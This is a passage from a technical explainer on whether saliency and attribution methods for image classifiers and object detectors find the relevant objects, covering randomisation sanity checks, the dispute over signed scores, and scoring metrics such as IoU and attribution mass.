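# Whether attribution methods that pass sanity checks find the right objects in images with several objects

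## Attribution maps, several objects, and how a map is scored

An attribution method scores each pixel of an input image for how much it matters to a model's output. Drawn as colours over the image, the scores form an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap. The model is usually a neural network that classifies photographs, and people use the map to find out which parts of a photograph the network relied on. Before trusting a method, researchers often run a sanity check, which scrambles the network's weights or its training labels and tests whether the map changes. Passing shows that the map depends on the network, but not that it marks the right objects. That is hardest to judge when an image contains several objects and only some of them affect the output.

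*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) uses the example of a baseball bat to show why "the right objects" must be defined carefully. Suppose a network has learned to detect whether a photograph contains a bat. Bats often appear with a hitter and a glove, so the network may reach the correct answer from those and ignore the bat, although most people would expect it to use the bat. The correct map for that network highlights the hitter and the glove but not the bat. Most people would suspect a fault in the method if they saw this map, and would accept an incorrect map that highlighted the bat. The network could also use the glove when a hitter is in the picture and the bat otherwise. The correct region would then change from one photograph to the next, even though the network stays the same.

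### What the model uses and what people expect it to use

The ground-truth region of an image contains the pixels of the objects that the model's output depends on, as established by the design of the task or by tests of the model. The expected region contains the pixels that a person thinks the model should use. In the example, the hitter and the glove make up the ground-truth region, and the bat is the expected region.

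A map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language software, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce convincing accounts of a model's decisions, but those accounts may not match how the model decided. The paper warns that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

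Most tests of attribution methods on photographs check whether the map highlights the region people expect, because annotators have drawn boxes around the objects and nobody knows which regions the network used. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues describe the prevailing attitude as "What Looks Good (as Expected) is Correct". These tests cannot distinguish a bad method from a network that uses unexpected evidence. If a map misses the expected object, the method may have failed, or the network may never have used that object. If it highlights the object, the method may have correctly shown what the network used, or it may highlight prominent objects whatever the network does.

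Kim and colleagues argue that a network with high test accuracy may not be using the object, because it can score well by exploiting spurious correlations in the dataset. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, describe classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and others that reported a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. Those networks relied on the grass, so the grass was part of the ground truth for their attribution maps.

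*Ablation Path Saliency* (2022), which scores maps against annotators' boxes, grants that the misses may be the most instructive cases, since they can reveal a classifier that relies on the background. It still expects a useful method to score about as well as the best existing ones, arguing that their high scores indicate that classifiers rely largely on the real objects. But a method that highlights objects regardless of the network would also score high, which weakens this argument. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) combines the box test with the Alteration Game, which measures only relevance to the classifier, and looks for cases where the two results diverge. Such cases can reveal a network that classifies effectively but in a counterintuitive way.

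### How the methods compute their scores

An image has many thousands of input values, and the network returns one score for the class in question. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are infinitely many ways to divide that score among the inputs so that the shares add up to the total, so every method needs a further principle to choose among them. The methods below differ mainly in that principle.

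Write $f_c(x)$ for the network's score for class $c$ on image $x$, before the last step that turns scores into probabilities. Write $x_i$ for one input value (one colour channel of one pixel) and $R_i$ for its attribution. The Gradient method takes the partial derivative, which is the rate at which the class score changes when the input value changes slightly:

$$R_i=\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

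SmoothGrad averages that derivative over $n$ copies of the image with random noise $\epsilon^{(k)}$ added, which removes much of the speckle from the map:

$$R_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x+\epsilon^{(k)}\big)$$

Gradient×Input multiplies the derivative by the input value, as an estimate of what the value contributes and not merely of how sensitive the score is to it:

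$$R_i=x_i\cdot\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A pixel with the value zero gets nothing under this formula, so the map depends on whether black or average grey counts as zero.

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline input $x'$, a reference image that stands for "no information", often plain black. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

$$R_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

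The attributions then sum to $f_c(x)-f_c(x')$, a property that the literature calls completeness.

Guided Backpropagation alters the way the gradient travels back through the network. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which let positive values through and turn negative ones into zero. Let $x_j^l$ be the value that enters such a unit and $R_j^{l+1}$ the signal that comes back to it from above. Guided Backpropagation passes on

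$$R_j^{l}=\mathbb{1}[x_j^{l}>0]\cdot\max\big(0,R_j^{l+1}\big)$$

and so keeps a signal only where both the forward value and the backward signal are positive. The ordinary gradient has the first factor and lacks the $\max$. Evidence against the class disappears from the map as a result.

Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of coarse feature maps $A^k$, each a small grid of $h\times w$ cells that records where some pattern occurs. It weights every feature map by its average gradient, adds them up and keeps the positive part:

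$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}},\qquad H=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big)$$

Software then stretches $H$ to the size of the image, so Grad-CAM yields soft blobs and no fine outlines. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this stretched map, $H^{\uparrow}$, by the Guided Backpropagation map to get detail inside the blobs:

$$R_i=H^{\uparrow}_i\cdot R_i^{\text{guided}}$$

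Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and divides it backwards, layer by layer, among the neurons in proportion to what each contributed. If neuron $j$ computes $z_j=\sum_i z_iw_{ij}+b_j$ from its inputs $z_i$, the epsilon rule assigns

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_iw_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}R_j$$

where the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by nearly zero. The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. Leaving out the bias $b_j$, it reads

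$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\frac{(z_iw_{ij})^+}{\sum_k(z_kw_{kj})^+}-\beta\frac{(z_iw_{ij})^-}{\sum_k(z_kw_{kj})^-}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

with $(\cdot)^+$ and $(\cdot)^-$ for the positive and negative parts. Arras and colleagues use the version with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, in which only positive contributions count. The choice of rule matters a good deal. In a ReLU network without biases, the epsilon rule in every layer reduces to Gradient×Input, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note in their survey of such equivalences, whereas the alpha-beta rule gives a different map.

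DeepLIFT compares the network's activations on the image with its activations on a baseline input. For each connection it computes a multiplier $m$, the change in the later neuron that the earlier one accounts for, divided by the change in the earlier one. It chains the multipliers through the intermediate neurons $h$ and multiplies the result by the change in the input:

$$m_{x_i f}=\sum_h m_{x_i h}\,m_{h f},\qquad R_i=m_{x_i f}\,(x_i-x'_i)$$

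These attributions also sum to $f_c(x)-f_c(x')$.

Shapley-based methods borrow a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. With $N$ the set of $d$ features and $v(S)$ the network's output when only the features in $S$ are present, the attribution is the average change that feature $i$ makes when the features arrive in random order:

$$R_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

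Calculating Shapley values exactly for $d$ features takes $2^d$ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Even a 64-by-64 image has 4,096 pixels, so DeepSHAP approximates the values by combining DeepLIFT multipliers over a set of baselines.

Occlusion is the simplest of the group. It covers a patch $p$ with a neutral value and records the drop in the class score:

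$$R_p=f_c(x)-f_c(x_{\setminus p})$$

Attribution methods give different scores for a toy network that detects whether two objects are both present. The network computes $f=x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 when their object is present and 0 when it is absent. Sarpong and Commey calculate that, for an image with both objects, the Shapley formula and Integrated Gradients with an empty baseline both give each object ½. If the baseline already contains the first object, Integrated Gradients gives the first object 0 and the second 1. Gradient and occlusion give each object 1.

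If the rule is instead "1 if either object is present", then $f=x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$. Covering one object doesn't change the output, because the other suffices, so occlusion gives both objects 0. The gradient is also 0 for both. Integrated Gradients from an empty baseline and the Shapley formula still give each object ½. All of these values are calculated correctly, but a blank map is a poor answer for someone who wants to know which objects the output depends on, and it arises only because there are two objects.

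### Why one centred object makes an easy test

Arras and colleagues observe that in standard image classification, the object of interest often lies in the middle and fills a large part of the picture. A map can then score well without any information from the network. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that pointing at the centre of every image gave surprisingly high accuracy. An edge detector has a similar advantage when a single object stands on a plain background, because the only edges are the object's own and all of the detector's output lands on or around it. Kim and colleagues include an edge detector and a random map among their comparisons because neither depends on the model.

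Testing on images with a single object also hides a more specific defect. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, cite findings that some backpropagation-based methods return the same map whichever of the network's outputs they are explaining. A map that always highlights the dog looks correct if the image shows only a dog, but it is wrong if the image also shows a cat and the map is supposed to explain the "cat" output.

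Images with several objects are a better test of an attribution method only if some of the objects are irrelevant to the output. A method that detects every object and highlights them all equally puts its whole score on the right object when the scene contains only one. If the scene contains ten objects of equal size and only one is relevant, that object gets a tenth of the score. Neither pointing at the centre nor detecting edges can fix this, because the image alone doesn't determine which object is relevant.

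Arras and colleagues argue that an ordinary classifier works as a feature detector, processing everything potentially relevant in the image in much the same way for all classes, and that only the last layer combines the features into separate class scores. Maps for different classes may therefore look alike even when the attribution method is accurate, and they consider it slightly excessive to demand that a method single out one object when the network learned from single-object photographs. A fair test needs a network whose task requires it to select objects. Arras and colleagues use a network that answers questions about rendered scenes of 3 to 10 objects, where the question determines which objects matter. Kim and colleagues train networks on drawn images in which a fixed decision rule links the objects to the label.

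### Four ways to score a map

Each score below compares a map with a target region $G$ of $K$ pixels. The same score can measure faithfulness, if $G$ is the ground-truth region, or agreement with people, if $G$ is the expected region.

In the pointing game, a map is a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies in $G$ and a miss otherwise. A method's result is its share of hits over many images. Kim and colleagues use the name more loosely, for any test of whether a map locates the expected region.

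Intersection over union (IoU) first turns the map into a set $M$ of selected pixels by some cut-off, then divides the overlap with $G$ by the combined area:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap G|}{|M\cup G|}$$

Attribution mass is the share of the map's total score that falls inside $G$:

$$\text{mass}=\frac{\sum_{p\in G}R_p}{\sum_{p}R_p}$$

Arras and colleagues call this measure relevance mass accuracy, and Kim and colleagues call it Attribution Focus Level. Kim and colleagues compute it once for the relevant objects and once for the irrelevant ones, and count a map as successful when the relevant objects score above one half.

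Rank accuracy takes the $K$ highest-scoring pixels and reports what fraction of them lie in $G$:

$$\text{rank accuracy}=\frac{|M_K\cap G|}{K}$$

where $M_K$ is the set of those $K$ pixels.

This example uses a 20-pixel image with a relevant object R and an irrelevant object I, each covering four pixels. The numbers in the two maps are invented.

```
Objects        Map A          Map B

R R . . .      8 2 1 1 1      3 3 0 0 0
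R R . . .      2 2 1 1 1      3 3 0 0 0
. . . I I      1 1 1 1 1      0 0 0 4 1
. . . I I      1 1 1 1 1      0 0 0 1 0
```

Map A has its highest value, 8, on the relevant object R, so it counts as a hit. Map B has its highest value, 4, on the irrelevant object I, so it counts as a miss. IoU compares R with the pixels that reach at least half of the map's maximum. In map A only the 8 qualifies, so the IoU is 1/4. In map B the 4 and all the 3s qualify, so the IoU is 4/5. The mass on R is 14 of 30 in map A and 12 of 18 in map B. The four highest pixels all lie on R in map A, but one of the four lies on I in map B.

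| Score, with R as the target | Map A | Map B | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | miss | A |
| IoU, cut at half the maximum | 0.25 | 0.80 | B |
| Attribution mass | 0.47 | 0.67 | B |
| Rank accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 | A |

The metrics disagree because each ignores different information. The pointing game uses only the brightest of the 20 pixels. Rank accuracy depends only on the order of the pixel values, so the uniform 1s in map A don't lower its score. They do lower its attribution mass score, because they add up to more than half of the total. Map A loses points on IoU with this cut-off because one pixel is far brighter than the rest. Arras and colleagues object to IoU more generally because it favours maps that cover the whole object, when a classifier may need only part of it. They recommend mass and rank accuracy as free of that bias. This is fully true of mass, but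 a perfect rank accuracy score still requires $K$ high pixels inside the object, so a map that correctly highlights one corner of it can lose points because of noise elsewhere.

The cut-off used to compute IoU matters as much as the formula. Kim and colleagues blur the map and compute IoU from its $K$ highest pixels. If $r$ is the rank accuracy of the blurred map, the overlap is $rK$ and the combined area is $2K-rK$, so $\text{IoU}=r/(2-r)$. IoU therefore ranks maps in the same order as $r$. Without the blur, map A would get an IoU of 1.00 and map B 0.60. The common pass mark of IoU above 0.5 requires more than two thirds of the top $K$ pixels to lie in the region. Kim and colleagues prefer attribution mass, and explain why with a toy case in which every pixel of a relevant object has the value 1, every pixel of an irrelevant object has 0.8, and the background has almost nothing. IoU from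 the top $K$ pixels is 1 for the relevant object and 0 for the irrelevant one, although the irrelevant object holds 24% of the attribution mass.

Attribution mass also has a weakness, which is that it depends on how the values at each pixel are pooled. It needs one non-negative number per pixel, but most methods return three signed values, one for each colour channel. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of pooling the three and reported the best for each method and score; sums of squares suited attribution mass. Squaring keeps the pixels in the same order but increases the brightest pixels' share of the total. Squaring the numbers in the grid raises the mass on R to 76 of 92 in map A, or 0.83, while map B has 36 of 54, still 0.67, so A is now the better map by attribution mass.

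The scores above treat R as the correct region. Suppose instead that people expected the network to rely on R, but it actually relied on I. Measured against I, map B scores better than map A on all four measures. It gets a hit rather than a miss, an IoU of 0.13 rather than 0, a mass of 0.33 rather than 0.13, and a rank accuracy of 0.25 rather than 0.

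## Randomisation experiments and which methods pass them

An attribution map cannot explain what a network learned if it stays the same when random numbers replace all of the network's learned weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea. The parameter randomisation test replaces some or all of a trained network's weights with random values, and the label randomisation test trains a second network of the same design on shuffled labels. A method passes if its maps change substantially.

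Adebayo and colleagues showed why such tests are needed using an edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. They compared its output for three photographs with the attribution maps of a trained classifier, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. An edge detector's outline of a bird is a believable explanation for the label "bird", so a viewer may accept it without noticing that it does not depend on the network.

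### How the tests work

Adebayo and colleagues ran experiments on Inception v3, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. They also trained two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing).

In cascading randomisation, the experimenter replaces the output layer's weights with random ones, computes the maps, then randomises the next layer down as well, and repeats this until every layer is random. Inception v3 takes 17 steps, one for each block of layers. In layer-by-layer randomisation, only one layer is random at a time and the others keep their trained weights, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

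For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained networks until they matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Because the labels no longer relate to the images, a network can do this only by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared the attribution maps for these networks with those for networks trained on the true labels, using the same test images. They point out that if a method gives the same map for a CT scan after the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it does not explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

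Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are, and several verdicts depend on which one is used. There were four:

- Rank correlation of absolute values. Spearman's rank correlation orders the pixels of each map by score and correlates the two orders. Taking absolute values first means that strong evidence against a class counts the same as strong evidence for it.
- Rank correlation with the signs kept.
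- SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares patterns of light and dark in small windows of the two maps.
- Correlation of gradient histograms (HOGs), which counts the directions of brightness change in each 16-by-16-pixel cell and correlates the counts.

Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and the histograms only on ImageNet. To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and all four gave values within 0.005 of zero.

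### The verdicts

Gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Their maps changed both as randomisation moved down the network and under shuffled labels, where the Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected patches. SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially in the label test.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps did not change on any network or dataset, however much of the network was random, and randomising single layers hardly affected them. Adebayo and colleagues also replaced all the weights in a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, and the Guided Backpropagation maps before and after were practically indistinguishable. Guided Backpropagation did slightly better on the label test. Its maps changed visibly, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit when the network had learned from random labels.

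Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input gave mixed results. With Inception v3 and a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird remained recognisable in the maps after several blocks of the network were randomised. The maps also stayed similar to the originals when compared by rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and the histograms, but rank correlation with signs dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

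Grad-CAM passes less clearly than the summary suggests. In the SSIM results for Inception v3, its curve is at the top of the chart with those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Someone who used only SSIM would have concluded that Grad-CAM fails.

### The dispute over signs

The argument about signs started before *Sanity Checks* came out. In a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that random and trained networks produce similar maps. They measured similarity only by the rank correlation of absolute values. By this measure, even Gradient seemed suspiciously insensitive to randomisation. Its correlation fell at first, then stayed steady while the middle of the network was randomised.

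Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in a short paper with two objections, both worked out on MNIST.

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the network, because it multiplies by the input factor $x_i-x'_i$. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so two maps of the same digit share many zeros, which raises the rank correlation of their absolute values. Two vectors that are zero in the same half of their positions and random positive numbers elsewhere have a rank correlation above 0.8. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between maps from trained and random networks fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. The remaining 0.4 also comes from the input factor, since multiplying a digit's pixels by two unrelated random vectors and correlating the absolute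 results gives 0.424 on average.

Sundararajan and Taly also objected to the use of absolute values, because a map of absolute values would not change if randomisation flipped the sign of every score. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included, and pictures that showed positive and negative scores separately revealed that parts of an "8" had switched sign. They argue that the workshop paper had not shown attribution methods to be untrustworthy, but they don't claim that their results make the methods trustworthy. They also accept that it is unclear how viewers interpret the difference between the maps.

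*Sanity Checks*, which the same group wrote partly in response, reports the correlation for both signed scores and absolute values. After that, the two sides hardly disagree about the numbers, only about which one matters, and this depends on how the map is used. A person looking at absolute values sees the same bird when the network is random, although a program that uses signed scores gets different information.

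The version without signs is more relevant to finding objects, because the squaring that Arras and colleagues found best for attribution mass removes the signs. On MNIST, the random network's Integrated Gradients map still lies on the strokes of the digit, because black pixels always score zero. Randomising the network changes the signs of the scores but not the region they occupy, so a pass that depends on signs is not evidence that a method finds the right location.

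*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) tests how much the input factor contributes by removing it. On an Inception network, the SSIM between trained and randomised maps was almost half as high without the factor, while signed rank correlation was near zero with or without it. On BERT, a language model, Integrated Gradients scores changed under randomisation with or without the factor. Each word's score in BERT is the sum of many signed scores, which tend to cancel, and words have no outline for the input factor to carry over.

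### Why a random network can still draw the object

For methods that multiply by the input, a linear model is enough to show the effect. If $f(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i$, the gradient at pixel $i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, so Gradient returns the weights and Integrated Gradients returns

$$R_i=(x_i-x'_i)\,w_i$$

With random weights, the Gradient map is white noise. The Integrated Gradients map is the same noise multiplied by the image, so it looks like a grainy copy of the image. In a separate experiment, Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that when they multiplied an image by random vectors, the image's structure dominated the result, especially when most of the image was empty. In a scene of several bright objects on a black background, multiplying by the image would put scores on all the objects, whether or not they were relevant.

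The gradient itself can also draw edges. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter $w$ over a grey image, passes the responses through ReLU units and adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 where the unit has switched it off. Away from the border, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

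up to the convention for indexing the filter. The brightness of the pixel doesn't appear in this formula. Only the nine on-or-off values around it do. In an evenly bright region all nine are the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some units are on and others off, and the gradient changes.

A one-dimensional version with invented numbers shows this. The filter adds each pixel to its left neighbour and subtracts 1.5 times its right neighbour. The row of pixels continues at the same brightness on both sides.

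```
Pixel        2     2     2     2     6     6     6     6
Response     1     1     1    -5    -1     3     3     3
Unit on?     1     1     1     0     0     1     1     1
Gradient    0.5   0.5  -0.5  -1.5    1     2    0.5   0.5
```

The dark and bright regions both get 0.5, and other values appear only around the edge. Nobody trained this filter to find edges. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but do not show, that something similar may happen in networks with many convolutional layers.

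The edge-detector comparison fits this account. Guided Backpropagation and its variants, whose maps barely changed under randomisation, also produced the maps most similar to an edge detector's output, as measured by SSIM. When Adebayo and colleagues blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much the same.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different cause in another group of methods, those that replace the ordinary backward pass with their own rules. They tested these methods mainly on two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and only DeepLIFT passed. LRP failed with the alpha-beta rule at its usual settings. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, each layer multiplies the scores coming back from above by a matrix without negative entries. The product of many such matrices approaches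 a matrix that maps every starting vector to the same direction. The choice of class therefore affects little more than the overall size of the scores that reach the image, and rescaling the map for display removes that difference. VGG-16's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image were almost identical, an example of the defect that Fong and colleagues mention.

When Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer, a whole map sometimes turned into its negative and changed in no other way. A signed correlation would have shown this as a large change, so they compared the trained network's map with both the new map and its negative, and kept the higher similarity.

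### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels every box, so a map has to explain one detection among many rather than a single label for the whole picture, as with a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the parameter test to Faster R-CNN, SSD and the newer EfficientDet-D0, three detectors trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They tested Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, to explain both the labels and the positions of the boxes.

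Padmanabhan and colleagues scored the maps by eye on six features, with a best possible total of 7. For example, a method gained a point if the random network's map covered more than one object, and lost a point if it still highlighted only the object in question. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5 and the two versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1. They conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the attribution method.

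Part of that difference arises because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, and Guided Backpropagation differs from Gradient only in how it treats them. The two methods are therefore identical on that detector, and Gradient also passes on classifiers. On Faster R-CNN, a checkerboard pattern in the random network's maps kept SSIM high.

The evidence is also thin, because the scores come from 15 images and the experimenters' own judgement. The paper says in one place that all the methods pass the parameter test, because the maps always changed in some way, and in another that Faster R-CNN fails it. It concludes that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests, but the experimenters ran the label test only on a version of SSD trained to find marine debris. In that test, the maps changed for every method, though for some kinds of debris only in texture and intensity. None of the six features records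 whether the trained detector's map covers the right object.

Papers that introduce methods for detectors tend to judge the maps by eye and report a pass. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) describes the maps from randomised weights as unintelligible, and *G-CAME* (2023) reports sensitivity to the weights of the detector YOLOX. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) tests a detector with a backbone, which extracts features from the camera images, and a decoder, which turns them into detections. With a trained backbone and a random decoder, the maps became very noisy but still highlighted some of the relevant objects. The paper counts this as a pass because the maps changed, but the result also means that some of the highlighting on the right objects didn't depend on anything the decoder had learned.

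### What a failure rules out

Adebayo and colleagues claim that a method which fails their randomisation tests cannot support tasks that require faithfulness to the model or to the process that generated the data, such as debugging a network. They allow that a failing method may still be useful where knowing the network's architecture is enough. They call the work a stepping stone towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". They do not claim that a passing method marks the right pixels, and theory does not guarantee that it will.

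In a follow-up, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) showed how much the task matters. They trained a classifier on dogs in front of bamboo and birds in front of sky, so that it learned to use the background, and compared each map with a mask of the background. Guided Backpropagation had failed the randomisation test, but its SSIM of 0.58 was close to Gradient's 0.62. In another experiment, they gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. For a mislabelled image, the maps from this network and from one trained with the correct label had an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99 across all methods. Gradient passes the test in which every label is shuffled, yet its maps were little help in finding individual wrong labels.

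Researchers still run the tests, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of VGG-16, but only as a complementary diagnostic, because later work has criticised the procedure. Summaries of the original results sometimes omit the conditions under which they hold. Sarpong and Commey cite *Sanity Checks* when they list Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input as passing both tests, although they warn that such results depend on the implementation, the architecture and the dataset. Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite the same paper to say that Integrated Gradients fails on images. Each result holds for one way of measuring similarity, so the table below gives the condition with each result.

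| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels | Where the verdict depends on a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | pass | pass | Looked steadier in the workshop paper, which used absolute values only |
| SmoothGrad | pass, as listed by Sarpong and Commey | pass | No dependence reported |
| Grad-CAM | pass | pass | SSIM on Inception v3 stays as high as for the methods that fail |
| Guided Backpropagation | fail | fail | Becomes Gradient in a network without ReLU units |
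| Guided Grad-CAM | fail | fail | No dependence reported |
| Gradient×Input | pass with signs, fail without | signs change, outline of the input stays | Sign and input factor |
| Integrated Gradients | pass with signs, fail without | signs change, outline of the input stays | Sign, input factor and shared zero pixels |
| DeepLIFT | pass | no verdict | Kokhlikyan and colleagues expect a failure on images if the input factor stays in |
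| LRP, epsilon rule | as Gradient×Input in ReLU networks without biases | no verdict | Sign and input factor |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | fail at the usual settings | no verdict | Large $\alpha$ and $\beta$ avoid the failure but give noisy maps |

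## Experiments that test the randomisation tests

Later experiments on the parameter randomisation test showed that maps can change for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, and that a faithful map should sometimes stay much the same.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began by showing that two tests rank attribution methods differently. They ran several methods on three classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and evaluated them with cascading randomisation and a form of occlusion. For the occlusion test, they blurred the 30 patches with the highest average scores in a map, one after another, and measured how far the network's output fell. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better on this test than Gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated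 Gradients, but the gradient methods did better on the randomisation test.

*Hidden Monotonicity* reports results that agree with the occlusion result. It deleted pixels from photographs in order of importance and measured the drop in VGG-16's class score. Guided Backpropagation scored 2.30, Integrated Gradients 1.85 and a random map 1.59, where higher is better. The comparison slightly favours Guided Backpropagation, because the paper used separate validation images to choose the layer at which to compute that method's maps.

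Occlusion isn't a perfect standard either. Binder and colleagues accept that a partly blurred photograph is somewhat implausible, and that altering it in other ways would give different numbers. But occlusion at least tests the trained network that people want to understand. Binder and colleagues find it unclear what practical property of that network the randomisation test measures, since nobody would use a network with random top layers.

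### Noise can produce a pass

Binder and colleagues explain part of the conflict by the way SSIM treats noise. For a small window at the same place in two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM is

$$\text{SSIM}=m\,s,\qquad m=\frac{C_1+2\mu_A\mu_B}{\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+C_1},\qquad s=\frac{C_2+2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\mu$ stands for the mean score in the window, $\sigma^2$ for the variance and $\sigma_{AB}$ for the covariance, which is positive when the two maps tend to be high at the same pixels. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that depend on the range of the scores.

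Their theorem fixes the means and considers all pairs of maps whose expected covariance is zero or more. Among these, the expected absolute SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, and this minimum is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

In the proof, the factor $m$ doesn't depend on the covariance, and its absolute value cannot exceed 1 because $2ab\le a^2+b^2$. The factor $s$ falls as the covariance falls, and equals the bound when the covariance is zero.

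For maps with scores between 0 and 1, $C_2$ is usually 0.0009. If both variances are 0.01, the bound is 0.0009/0.0209, or about 0.04. A method that ignored the network and filled every map with new random numbers would therefore get a nearly perfect result, because the test counts low similarity as success. In an image with several objects, the method would find the relevant one only by chance.

Noise can also hide a failure. Suppose half of each map's variance comes from a pattern that stays the same when the weights are randomised, and the other half comes from unrelated noise. If each map has a total variance of 0.01, the covariance between them is 0.005. With equal means, SSIM is 0.0109/0.0209, or 0.52. Without the noise it would be 1. The method would appear to depend fairly strongly on the network's weights, even though the only informative part of its map had not changed.

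This matters for the gradient methods because the gradients of deep ReLU networks vary from pixel to pixel much like noise, an effect called gradient shattering. Gradient×Input has the same noise, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad have less of it because they average many gradients. Binder and colleagues think this noise is why some noisy gradient methods get the lowest SSIM values.

Choosing another measure doesn't solve the problem. Binder and colleagues prove that zero covariance between the ranks also minimises Spearman's rank correlation, again among maps whose covariance is not negative. They then consider the mean squared difference between two maps, after dividing each map by the square root of its mean squared score. Its expected value is

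$$2-\frac{2\sigma_{AB}}{\sqrt{E[A^2]\,E[B^2]}}-\frac{2\mu_A\mu_B}{\sqrt{E[A^2]\,E[B^2]}}$$

This is largest when the covariance is zero, and approaches 2 if the means are also close to zero. Gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2 in the experiments, which Binder and colleagues see as a possible sign of gradient noise. However, a noise-free method whose maps changed completely would also score 2. The theorems prove that noise is enough to pass the test, but not that the gradient methods pass only because of noise.

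Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the test only to decide whether randomisation affects a method's maps at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Even for that purpose, researchers need to check for noise. Running a method twice on the same network and image would show whether it draws random numbers, but it wouldn't detect gradient shattering, because the same network and image always give the same gradient.

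### Random top layers leave much of the network unchanged

Cascading randomisation begins at the output, so for most of the test the lower layers still have their trained weights. Binder and colleagues write such a network as

$$f(x,\theta_R)=g(\phi(x),\theta_R)$$

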